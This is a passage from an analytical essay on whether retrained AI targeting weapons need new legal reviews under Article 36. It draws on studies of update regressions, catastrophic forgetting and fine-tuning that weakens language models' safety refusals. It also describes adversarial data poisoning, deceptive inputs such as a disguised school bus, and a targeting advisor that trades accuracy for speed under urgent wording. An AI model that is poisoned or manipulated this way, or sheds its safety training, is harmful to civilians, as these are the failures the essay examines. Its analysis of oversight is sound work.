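An update to a language model can also raise its average score while making it worse on some questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small models, ten times each. One update raised the score by 1.6 percentage points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. The other update raised the score by 2.8 points, and that model got better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%, though chance could account for that number of losses. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes in the first update. Repeated runs matter less for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, but a slightly different picture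 may still get a different answer.

### Forgetting

Retraining can also destroy one of a network's existing skills entirely, because its skills share the same weights and nothing in the new examples penalises the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot was fine-tuned only on new tasks. Afterward, it succeeded 93% of the time on the new tasks, but its success rate on ten earlier handling tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of those it fell to zero.

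The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, mixing old examples in with the new. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), one method of adapting a robot to tasks such as opening a drawer lowered its performance by 36 to 53 percentage points compared with the original model. Rehearsal reduced the loss to between 10 and 22 points, and the researchers' own method eliminated it. *ACCRUE* (2026) reports a similar gap between methods, with forgetting scores of 0.53 for ordinary rehearsal and 0.04 for the new method on one series of tasks.

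Forgetting also depends on the model and on how people train it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large robot models forget much less. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that models forget less when they learn from the results of their own attempts than when they copy examples. Operator corrections are examples to copy, so the usual form of field retraining may cause more forgetting.

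Most of this evidence comes from robots handling objects, but researchers working on radar target recognition report the same problem. According to *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), models often get worse at recognising old types of target as they learn new ones. Rehearsal needs a stock of old examples, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes radar data as scarce, with few types of target and far more images of common ones than rare ones. A unit at the front may have no old examples unless someone stored them with the model.

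Retraining can reduce a model's restraint as well as its skill. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary questions and answers with nothing harmful in them. They produced 150 versions and tested them with 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. Models trained on human-written answers complied substantially more often than the originals in every case. Chance also affected the results. In the most extreme case, the same training on the same data produced models that complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on a random number used in training. Approving a training procedure therefore does not establish how each model it produces will behave.

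Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this loss of safety as forgetting. Of the methods they tried, rehearsing stored safety examples along with the original model's responses to them worked best. Targeting models do not refuse requests, so these results apply to them only by analogy. But a model trained not to target ambulances could forget that training in the same way, because a night of training on pictures of tanks does not reinforce it.

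### What operators' corrections leave out

Even a model that forgets nothing during retraining can learn to make mistakes. Operator interventions record only the failures that someone noticed. If the model and the soldier both miss a camouflaged tank, the model has no correction to learn from. If the model labels a bus as a troop carrier and the soldier agrees, the mistake enters the training data as a correct answer.

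It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an intervention was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a car that brakes and does not crash. The safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate that from the recordings, and the simulation may be wrong. Similarly, a soldier who stops an attack on a suspicious truck may never find out what was in it.

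Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. A log may show that a system made four errors without showing whether they were false alarms or missed dangers. A weapons reviewer needs to know, for example, whether the system mistook a tractor for a tank or a tank for a tractor.

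Operators may intervene less often because a system has improved or because they have got used to trusting it. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions about self-driving cars on the number of interventions, though they think it is useful for planning. Combat adds time pressure. ARI, a US policy group, argued in an April 2026 paper that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people have only moments to decide and tend to trust the machine. Rubber-stamping would also spoil the training data, because each approval would train the model as if its output had been correct.

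Field samples are also small, and a team needs much less data to change a system than to test it. *Fine-Tuning VLAs* describes adapting a real robot arm with 30 demonstrations, which took 2.2 minutes in all. Showing that the arm fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take nearly 3,000 attempts.

Those few examples will also come from wherever the unit is. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeated tuning for one setting can make a weapon worse in others, including places its original training covered. A unit that has spent a month in a forest might retrain its model every night in ways that seem to improve it, and not discover that the model has become worse in towns until it moves to one.

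A harmful habit can persist after a robot stops accepting corrections from the user who taught it. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes robots that learn online from several users' corrections. A robot arm that one user had taught harmful habits succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for an arm trained without that user. In a separate delivery task, the researchers stopped accepting corrections from the harmful user and let the others continue teaching. One bad habit soon disappeared because the others corrected it whenever it occurred. Another remained at about 15% of its original strength because the robot kept training on the harmful user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections almost eliminated it. A military unit could delete one user's corrections only if it had recorded who made each correction.

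### When the enemy shapes the data

The enemy decides much of what a military sensor records, and so has some influence over what a model learns from that data. Putting tyres on tanks is meant to fool the current model, but if the next model learns to react to tyres, the enemy has made it less reliable too, perhaps unintentionally.

An enemy may also do this deliberately. ARI expects adversaries to use data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and inputs designed to deceive a finished model. Alssum and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened language models' safety more when the data included harmful examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that some damaging examples look harmless and can get past filters that catch openly harmful ones.

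Even an update that nobody has tampered with can make a system easier for the enemy to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that a new model may misclassify manipulated inputs that the old one classified correctly. Tests on ordinary images would not reveal this, so engineers also have to repeat their tests with manipulated inputs after each update. Rear facilities are better placed than a unit at the front to run these tests, and to compare one unit's data with data from other units before training on it.

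### How much of the gap can engineers close?

For target recognition, engineers can quickly replace some of the lost evidence. A computer can run a small model over 30,000 stored images in minutes, which is enough for a regression test to meet the numerical requirement for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the collection includes enough civilian vehicles, and the engineers score them separately, the test would also catch a jump from 1% to 9%. This is a strong argument against the claim that nobody can test an overnight update.

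However, the test collection contains past cases, and a unit usually retrains because something new has appeared. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they are in effect training it on the test images, and a good score becomes weaker evidence each time. Stored images also cannot show how the whole weapon behaves with its real camera, vehicle and radio link. That requires live trials, and engineers cannot run 3,000 of those overnight.

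Simulation can supply cases nobody has photographed, such as a trailer full of tyres in snow. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven more than 20 million on real roads. They accept simulated evidence only as far as assessors can trust the simulator. A simulator is least trustworthy when it models a disguise the enemy has just invented.

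Some evidence comes only from use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem this creates for self-driving cars. Developers need wide deployment to be confident that a car is safe, but they need that confidence to justify deploying it. Releasing an update in stages limits the risk but takes time. A brigade might give a new model to one unit first and have the crew approve every target. If the unit's vehicles make 200 identifications on the first night, and someone later confirms that all were correct, this supports an error rate below about 1.5%.

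If the update performs badly, the unit can restore the previous version. Rollback shortens the time a bad model is in use, provided somebody notices the problem, but it also brings back the fault that prompted the retraining, and it cannot undo a strike. The unit could instead keep both models and use the old one only where the new one seems likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried this with language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* and found no warning sign that worked across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, only one of the three updates they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

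The best protection may be code that retraining does not change. Salako and Muhammad describe a design for self-driving cars in which one part proposes an action, a second checks it, and a third brings the car to safety if the check fails. If the checker and the fallback are conventional software, their test results remain valid when the learned part changes. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument but caution that a retrained model makes different mistakes, which the safety system may not catch as well as it caught the old ones. Fixed code can stop a drone from attacking outside a set area, whatever the model has learned, but it cannot tell whether a vehicle inside that area is a tractor or a tank.

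With all these measures, engineers could probably establish within hours that an update has not broken anything they have stored tests for. It is harder to test how the system handles the new case it was retrained on. Suppose a crew has gathered 300 pictures of tanks with tyres on them and kept 60 back for testing. A perfect score on those 60 would be evidence that the weapon misses fewer than about 5% of such tanks, which may be good enough for a commander who wants it to find tanks again. But the test would not show whether the weapon mistakes farm trailers loaded with tyres for tanks, because the crew had no reason to photograph any trailers.

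## When does retraining turn a reviewed weapon into a new one?

Article 36 requires a state to review a "new" weapon during its study, development, acquisition and adoption. A weapon that troops already use has been through all four stages. If a technician then retrains its targeting model, a lawyer can apply Article 36 again only by treating the retrained weapon as new.

The treaty gives no measure of how much a reviewed weapon must change to count as new. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, even a forty-year-old missile is new if the state is buying it for the first time. An existing weapon also counts as new if it is modified "in a way that alters its function", as does a weapon that has passed a review but "is subsequently modified".

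These two phrases set different thresholds. The first requires another review only if the modification alters what the weapon does. The second has no such condition, so read literally it would require another review even after repainting. The ICRC almost certainly did not intend that, but the guide does not say which changes are too minor to count. The ICRC's 2026 position paper is more specific about machine learning, and calls for another review when learning alters how a weapon recognises or engages targets.

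In 2006 a modification usually meant that people had fitted a new warhead or sight. The guide's wording does not limit modifications to changes people make by hand, so a weapon that alters its own behaviour through online learning could also count as new. But nobody decides to make such a change, so there is no obvious moment to ask for a legal review.

### How states word the threshold

Britain has one of the lowest thresholds for a new review. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, and a novel use of existing equipment may need one too. The ministry's lawyers also write "non-reviews", which record a decision that equipment such as a new navigation device needs no weapons review. Even then, they consider whether the device affects the vehicle or aircraft carrying it enough to require a new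 review of the whole platform. This would cover the machine-gun vehicle whose crew teaches it to cross rough ground faster, and so takes it into conditions that its reviewer did not clear.

The Australian Department of Defence requires its lawyers to review "new or materially modified" weapons before they enter service. This requirement is harder to apply to a model that a technician retrains at the front than to a gun that comes back from the factory with a different barrel, because the retrained weapon never leaves service.

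The American services have used different thresholds. A 2011 Air Force policy, which the U.S. Department of Defense quoted in 2017, required a legal review of all weapons "developed, acquired or modified", whatever the size of the modification. The Army's rule is narrower. Writing for the Lieber Institute, McKee and Colclough explain that the original legal opinion no longer holds once soldiers have substantially changed either the intended use of a fielded system or its anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review it again. (Directive 3000.09 has a separate test for when a changed weapon needs another senior review.)

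Retraining can change a weapon's anticipated effects without changing its intended use. A lawyer can usually learn the intended use by asking the crew why they wanted the update, and often they want the weapon to do its old job again. But no one can tell from the crew's intentions whether retraining has changed the anticipated effects, which presumably include harm to civilians.

In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, argues that not every change needs a new review. Even for a significant change, he says only that the reviewer "should consider whether a new review may be required". Meier was writing mainly about soldiers who fit grenades and other explosives to small drones, a change anyone can see, whereas a retrained drone looks the same as before. Counting the altered weights would not show whether a change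 is significant either, because fine-tuning can shift nearly all of them slightly and either leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged or make a few of its answers much worse.

None of these rules gives a figure for "substantially", "materially" or "significant". Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, says where the threshold lies is one of the live questions in the field. Similar wording raised some concern in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Under the draft text, machine learning must not "significantly" modify a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention.

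### Buchan's test of material change

Buchan treats an existing weapon as new when it has been materially changed, which reviewers have to judge case by case. In one of Buchan's examples, a state uses AI software for passive defence inside its own computer networks, and engineers then modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks. The modified software needs a legal review. In another example, engineers make a drone smaller and lighter so that it burns less fuel. The drone works as it did before, so the old review stands.

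Buchan concludes that states do not have to review AI-enabled weapons continuously throughout their lives. Australia's 2024 guide instead extends the legal review of autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service, and some scholars agree with this approach. Buchan's position lets a state with few weapons lawyers save them for material changes, but it depends on somebody knowing when such a change has happened. Engineers who teach a defensive program to attack know they have made a material change, but people who retrain a targeting model may not know what it learned beyond what they intended.

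Elsewhere, Buchan's article gives learning as one of several reasons why test results may not be enough for a reviewer. Technical experts must then show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its deployment. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully.

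This means much of the work must be done in the first review. A reviewer who expects a weapon to learn can set limits that are meant to hold whatever it learns, and then has less need to review it again after each change. Buchan does not explain how to recognise a material change that comes about through learning, and neither of the two examples involves one. Retraining falls between them, because the weapon keeps its old job, as the lighter drone did, but its choice of targets may change, as the cyber software's did.

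### Optimisation and modification

Some legal writers on learning weapons have proposed a more exact test that separates optimisation from modification. A weapon optimises its behaviour when it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal. For example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets may learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, by an amount that depends on the target's distance and speed. Nobody could have predicted exactly where it would aim, but its purpose is still to locate and shoot targets. Modification does more than make the weapon more efficient.

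Keeping a weapon's goal fixed is not legally sufficient, because the weapon can learn more dangerous ways to pursue it. The weapon in the example might learn that it hits more often when vehicles have stopped, and that vehicles often stop at crowded markets. The writers therefore add the condition that learning counts as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of illegal behaviour. In their example, the weapon must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its reviewer expected, even if doing so would destroy more targets.

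Learning that meets this condition needs no new review, though a state might think one prudent. Learning that changes the type of risk to civilians, or increases the degree of risk, does need one, because the rule on precautions also covers a state's choice of weapons and tactics. If the risk has changed, someone has to reassess whether that choice still meets the rule, and the writers hold that this requires human judgement.

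Retraining can change the type of risk even when it lowers the degree. Suppose a model mistakes 10 out of 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, and all 10 are lorries. After retraining, it mistakes only 6, but 3 of those are ambulances, which the law specially protects. The weapon is now safer for civilian traffic overall, but it still needs a new review because the lawyer who cleared it had no reason to consider ambulances.

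The degree of risk is harder to apply. Retrained models commonly make mistakes on cases the old model got right, as Yan and colleagues found with photographs, and some of these cases will probably be civilian vehicles. If a single new mistake like this counts as an increase in risk, nearly every retrained targeting model needs a review. If reviewers allow new mistakes as long as the model corrects at least as many old ones, they need reliable error rates for civilians before and after the update. They would also have to decide how small an increase they can ignore, because the test doesn't set a threshold. The test does at least focus the review on danger rather than on how much code or data has changed.

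William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, writes that it seems legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but that it is unacceptable for a weapon to loosen preset limits that reflect targeting law. For learning that falls between these cases, Boothby wants tests to establish how it is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law. This standard is very demanding because it takes many trials to support a claim about even a single version.

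Boothby's line is clearest when the limits are numbers someone has typed in. Suppose a weapon attacks only when its model is at least 90% confident that it sees a tank, and tanks with tyres on them score about 70%. If the crew lowers the setting to 70%, they loosen a preset limit without retraining the model. If they instead retrain the model until those tanks score 90%, the setting stays the same, but the weapon now attacks shapes it previously left alone, some of which may be civilian. A reviewer who checked only the settings would miss this change.

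A single update can also include some changes that call for a new review and others that don't. For example, one night of training may make a model better at recognising ambulances but worse at recognising tractors.

### Applying the tests to tyres on tanks

Whether an update that teaches a weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them calls for a new review depends on which test a lawyer uses:

| Test | What calls for a new review | Result for the tyres update |
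|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide, 2006 | A modification that alters the weapon's function, or any modification after a review | Yes on the second wording, arguable on the first |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Any change in use or capability | Yes, because the weapon can recognise something it could not recognise before |
| US Army rule | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | The use is the same, and the effects are unknown without tests |
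| Buchan | A material change | Unknown without tests |
| Optimisation or modification | A change in the type of risk to civilians, or a greater degree of it | Unknown without tests |

McKee and Colclough suggest that the Army define "substantial modification" more strictly and consider at what point retraining a lawful, previously reviewed system on new enemy tactics requires another review. They do not answer that question themselves.

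Retraining the weapon to recognise tanks disguised with tyres keeps its goal the same, but the retrained model may also mistake civilian lorries carrying tyres for tanks. Whether the update is an optimisation or a modification depends on how it changes that risk. Suppose engineers test both versions on 1,000 pictures of such lorries, and the reviewed version mistakes 4 of them for tanks. If the retrained version mistakes 3, the update was an optimisation. If it mistakes 60, the risk to these lorries has risen fifteenfold and the update was a modification. The crew's purpose, training pictures and training method could be the same in both cases.

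A unit therefore cannot use the distinction to decide beforehand which updates to send to a lawyer. Someone has to run the tests first, and has to think of including lorries loaded with tyres. A crew that does not think of this can report in good faith that it has only optimised the weapon, and a commander who needs the weapon back by morning has a strong reason to accept that report.

A state could presume that any retraining of target recognition is a modification until tests indicate otherwise. This comes close to the ICRC's position and places the burden of proof on the people who want to use the update, but a weapon may stand idle while the enemy's tanks advance. Under the opposite presumption, the unit gets its weapon back sooner but may discover the problem with lorries only after the weapon has attacked one. The first presumption better fits the purpose of Article 36, which the ICRC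 guide describes as determining whether weapons are lawful before they enter a state's arsenal.

The presumption need not lead to a full review every time. A lawyer could record why an update does not need one, similar to a British non-review, but would still need test results on civilian vehicles to justify that decision.

### Many small updates

A unit that retrains its model every night makes hundreds of updates a year. The model could become very different from the one the lawyer reviewed, even if no single update looks significant.

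Suppose the reviewed model mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The unit's legal adviser asks to hear about any update that raises this rate by more than half a percentage point. Each night's retraining raises it by 0.2 points, so the adviser never hears anything, and after 30 nights the rate is 7%. Testing each version against the previous night's would give little warning. In a sample of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the model would make about 10 mistakes one night and 12 the next, a difference that could easily be chance. If the crew instead compares each version with the reviewed one, the model passes the adviser's limit on the third night. A sample of 1,000 might not reveal it that soon, but after two weeks the model would make about 38 mistakes to the reviewed version's 10, which is hard to overlook.

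The range of targets can grow in the same way. A crew might first teach the weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them, then tanks under metal cages, then armoured troop carriers, then army lorries, and finally pick-up trucks with machine guns. Each addition has a good military reason, and each new target resembles the one before it. But the lawyer cleared the weapon for use against tanks, and it now attacks pick-up trucks that differ from a farmer's mainly in having a machine gun in the back.

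The existing rules could be read as judging modifications either cumulatively or one at a time. The Army's rule concerns the validity of the original legal opinion, which suggests comparing the current weapon with the one the opinion described. The second phrase in the ICRC guide also supports this reading, since it refers to a weapon that has passed a review and changes afterwards. But the Army's rule applies when soldiers modify a system in a way that substantially changes it, and a unit could read this as a test for each modification separately. On that reading, one large update would invalidate the opinion, but 30 small updates with the same combined result would not. This is hard to defend, because a unit could avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

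To measure change from the reviewed version, the unit has to keep a copy of that version, its test results and a record of every later change. Pump Court Chambers advises developers to keep logs that show what changed between one release and the next. Those logs are useful, but a lawyer who read them one at a time would see only a series of small changes. If ten units each retrain their own model, someone has to compare each model with the reviewed version separately, because the models may have changed in different ways.

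If the lawyer asks only whether the weapon has become much worse since the last approval, a series of reviews can approve the same slow decline that the nightly updates produced. The lawyer therefore has to judge the weapon against the law each time. How often to hold these reviews and what each should cover are separate problems.

### When the software stays the same and the surroundings change

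A legal opinion may no longer hold even if the military freezes the software, because a reviewer assesses a weapon together with its expected use. A model that nobody retrains will treat a given image exactly as it did in the tests, but troops may use the weapon differently. As the ICRC wrote in 2006, a weapon may pass the review when troops use it in one manner and fail when they use it in another.

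Suppose a frozen model recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The reviewer cleared the weapon for open country that most civilians have left. The front then moves to a town:

| | Open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 200 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 200 | 4,000 |
| Tanks that the model identifies | 190 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles that it mistakes for tanks | 2 | 40 |
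| Share of its identifications that are wrong | 1% | 68% |

The model's accuracy on each kind of vehicle has not changed, but about two-thirds of the vehicles it would attack in the town are civilian.

In reality the error rates would probably change as well. Buchan warns that systems trained on incomplete or biased data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. The enemy can also study a model that never changes. In one of Buchan's examples, someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that an AI system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. A frozen model would remain vulnerable to the same trick until someone updated or withdrew it.

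Some of the tests cover changes of use better than others. Under the British rule, a change of use leads to further review even if the equipment is the same. Pump Court Chambers likewise thinks that using a system in a different environment, or against a different class of target, could raise the legal questions again. The Army's rule, as McKee and Colclough describe it, applies when soldiers modify the system. Moving an unmodified weapon into a town could greatly change its effects, but a unit might conclude that the rule did not apply.

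Not every change of surroundings needs a new weapons review. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting, where a number of participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions a reviewer had assumed. They could then tell whether they needed a further review of the weapon or only legal advice on a particular operation. If a unit passes through a town for an afternoon, its commander can take such advice and leave the weapon switched off. If the army now expects to fight mostly in towns, the weapon's normal use has changed, and the old review no longer covers it.

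A change in the law can also require a new review. Buchan argues that a state must review even an unchanged weapon again when the state's international obligations change, and the ICRC guide includes existing weapons among those to be reviewed if a new treaty may affect their legality. Norway's rules, which the guide quotes, provide for this. If states agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons, those that join may have to review systems again even if the software has not changed for years.

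The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* describes a review method for autonomous weapons that includes a governance stage, in which the state monitors whether a weapon remains lawful while it is used in conflict. Weapons with frozen software would need this monitoring too, though it would have to track changes in their surroundings more than in the software.

Freezing still gives a commander one advantage. The reviewer's conditions still describe the weapon accurately, so the commander can compare them with the place where the unit is fighting. After retraining, that description may be wrong, and nothing outside the vehicle would show it. The comparison is easy when a unit drives from open fields into a town. It is harder when a weapon that a lawyer cleared for empty roads stays switched on as civilians gradually return to a district they had fled, a few cars each day.

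## How could a review cover a weapon that keeps changing?

Before troops first use a weapon, a state could examine everything the weapon might learn. It could also review the weapon again at intervals, treat each approval as provisional and revise it as reports come in, or approve certain changes in advance. A state can combine these approaches, but each has a weakness that the others only partly fix.

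### Reviewing everything the weapon might learn

On a plain reading, Article 36 requires the whole review to be finished before the weapon enters service. For a weapon that learns in use, reviewers would have to assess how it learns as well as how it behaves now. They would need to foresee what the weapon might encounter, work out how each experience would change it, and satisfy themselves that every possible result would be lawful.

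The difficulty of reviewing a weapon that keeps changing depends on how much it can change. A gun turret that could learn only how far ahead of a moving target to aim, in steps of a tenth of a degree from 0 to 5 degrees, would have 51 possible settings, and engineers could test them all. The navigation planner that Wang and colleagues retrained from operator interventions had eight settings. If each could take ten values, there would be 100 million combinations, and a computer that simulated one drive per second would need more than three years to try them all. A network that recognises targets may have millions of weights, so nobody could list its possible versions.

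Each version would also behave differently in different surroundings. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) quotes a 2015 US Air Force report that found "too many possible states and combination of states" to test them all. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number by simplifying the surroundings, as factories do for robots. Kwik thinks armies could do this only in areas they almost completely control, though some environments, such as underwater, are already less cluttered.

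Legal writers who study learning weapons conclude that exhaustive review in advance is probably not feasible except for the most tightly constrained systems. Reviewers may not even be able to estimate confidently how likely a learning weapon is to stay within the law.

Limits that retraining cannot change could make prior review possible even for a weapon that uses a large neural network. The reviewer would assume the worst about what the model will learn and check what the rest of the weapon would still allow. For example, fixed software might let a ship's defensive gun fire only at objects approaching faster than 500 metres per second. Whatever the model learned, the gun could not fire at a fishing boat or an airliner, because neither travels that fast. But the gun would also ignore many anti-ship missiles, which are slower than the limit. This approach would not work as well for an anti-tank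 weapon, because no such simple measurement distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

### Reviewing the weapon again at intervals

If reviewers cannot foresee what a weapon will learn, they can review it again after it has learned. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, supported assessing systems throughout their lives, as did the legal scholars James Farrant and Christopher Ford in 2017.

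In 2021 Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described how a review might cover a changing weapon through runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates. The state would first certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that the assessment was incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who could reassess it and require corrections. Vestner and Rossi thought this would also help commanders, because no commander would entrust critical tasks to a system they couldn't control.

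The main objection is that Article 36 is preventive. W. Hays Parks, an American specialist in weapons law, read it as covering weapons that a state has yet to adopt. If a vehicle learns on Monday to treat farm trailers as tanks and a lawyer examines it on Friday, the vehicle could attack trailers for four days before anyone reviews the new behaviour, even if the lawyer then finds the fault at once.

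Repeated review also lacks a firm basis in the treaty. Kwik finds it difficult to derive from Article 36 a duty to keep reviewing a weapon after its adoption, and Buchan thinks only a material change requires another review. A state may still choose to do more, as Australia plans to.

The legal writers who separate optimisation from modification answer the preventive objection by requiring each review, including the first, to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review. If reviewers can be sufficiently certain that the weapon will stay within those bounds, it never uses a behaviour they have not considered, and the reviews together satisfy Article 36.

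In symbols, the condition is:

R(t, d) ⊆ A

R(t, d) is the set of behaviours the weapon could show during the d days after a review at time t, including those it shows already. A is the approved scope, meaning the behaviours, targets, environments and uses that the review covers. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set must also be in the second. R grows if the interval between reviews is longer or if the weapon can learn more each day, so a state can meet the condition by reviewing more often, limiting what the weapon can learn, or both.

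Take a model that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The reviewer has decided that the weapon could still be used lawfully, under the conditions of the approval, with an error rate of up to 3%. If engineers can guarantee that no night's retraining adds more than 0.2 percentage points, the longest interval is:

(3 − 1) / 0.2 = 10 nights

But the starting figure of 1% is only an estimate. If it comes from 10 mistakes in a test on 1,000 vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be 1.7%, which would leave room for only six nights.

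Days are also a poor measure of learning. A vehicle parked in a depot may learn nothing in a week, while one in heavy fighting could collect a month's worth of corrections in a day. A better limit would be a set number of updates between reviews, after which the weapon would stop learning. Otherwise, a weapon could change beyond its approved scope because fighting kept reviewers from reaching it.

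The weakest part of this calculation is the guarantee of 0.2 points, because ordinary fine-tuning provides no such guarantee. Engineers can limit how far the weights move, but even a small movement can change some of the model's answers. They can also test each update and reject the harmful ones, but they might need tens of thousands of images of civilian vehicles to reliably detect a change from 1% to 1.2%.

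Without a credible limit on each update, the safest approach is to review every version before troops use it. The weapon could still collect corrections and train all day, as long as it kept using the last approved version. In effect, this would be offline learning with frequent releases. The weapon would lose the ability to adapt during a battle, which is the main military reason for wanting online learning.

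### Treating every approval as provisional

Periodic reviews are meant to find changes in the weapon, but sometimes only people's knowledge of it changes. Kwik imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because of a pattern in the region's traditional clothing. The model makes the mistake only when the pattern appears at a particular angle. The testers had included typical local clothing but missed that angle. Neither the software nor the surroundings have changed, so a rule requiring a new review after a modification would not apply.

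Kwik proposes a framework called iterative assessment, with one mechanism for reviewers and another for commanders. Under the reviewers' mechanism, iterative review, an approval records only what the reviewer reasonably believes given the information available at the time. The state keeps collecting data from deployments, without waiting for complaints, and reviewers revise their opinion as they learn more. Any new restriction takes effect immediately. In the drone example, reviewers might prohibit the drones in regions where people commonly wear clothing with distinctive patterns.

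Kwik doubts that reviewers could react within the month, so the framework also includes iterative assessment in deployment, which commanders carry out. They have to monitor what happens to civilians after each attack and share the results with neighbouring units and their superiors. A platoon that sees one mistaken attack may assume it was chance, but if six platoons out of ten report the same mistake, their commanders have good reason to suspect a fault in the model.

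The commanders then have to act on what they know, even if they don't know the cause. Kwik accepts several responses as reasonable. One commander might stop using the drones. Another might order more surveillance and send the drones only where there are no local civilians. A third might use them only for defence, in places where there are no civilians to misidentify.

But Kwik rejects the response of a fourth commander, who keeps using the drones after checking that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing. In the story the clothing is the cause, but the commander cannot confirm this because the reports show only that the drones endanger local civilians. Kwik argues that commanders should guard against the broadest plausible explanation until they have better evidence.

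Even finding the cause may not justify further use. In Kwik's other example, a language model that advises officers on targets treats hurried wording in their requests as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. Engineers could tell the officers to avoid certain words, but Kwik thinks it would be more prudent to retire the system and test it extensively, because a model that responds to urgency might also respond to anger or desperation.

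Iterative assessment is meant to prevent the next accident, on the premise that the first may be unavoidable. Kwik presents it as best practice, not existing law, and considers it consistent with the spirit of the law as long as the reviewer was reasonably convinced at the time that the weapon was lawful. That defence is stronger when a hidden flaw survived thorough testing than when retraining introduced the flaw the night before. In the second case, someone chose to use a new version and could have tested it first.

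The framework also depends on information that armies often fail to collect. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan (2024), who found that the United States military devotes too few resources to assessing its attacks afterwards and that the data are often incomplete. Most assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose, and they rarely account for its effect on civilians.

This gives commanders an incentive to avoid receiving reports. Kwik notes that nobody can judge a commander's inaction unreasonable if the risk was not yet foreseeable, so a commander who has received few reports may be harder to blame than one who has received many. Kwik thinks commanders must take feasible steps to reduce uncertainty, but people could dispute what is feasible when surveillance drones are scarce. An army that adopted the framework would probably have to make reporting compulsory.

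### How civil regulators approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let the agency authorise planned changes when it authorises the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without another application.

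The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- A description of the modifications. These should be few and specific, and the manufacturer should say how often it expects to make them.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
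- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans again in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

One example in the 2024 text is a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. A version that passes the tests can go straight into use. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This could be very useful, but the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer it because the plan included neither that function nor a way to test it.

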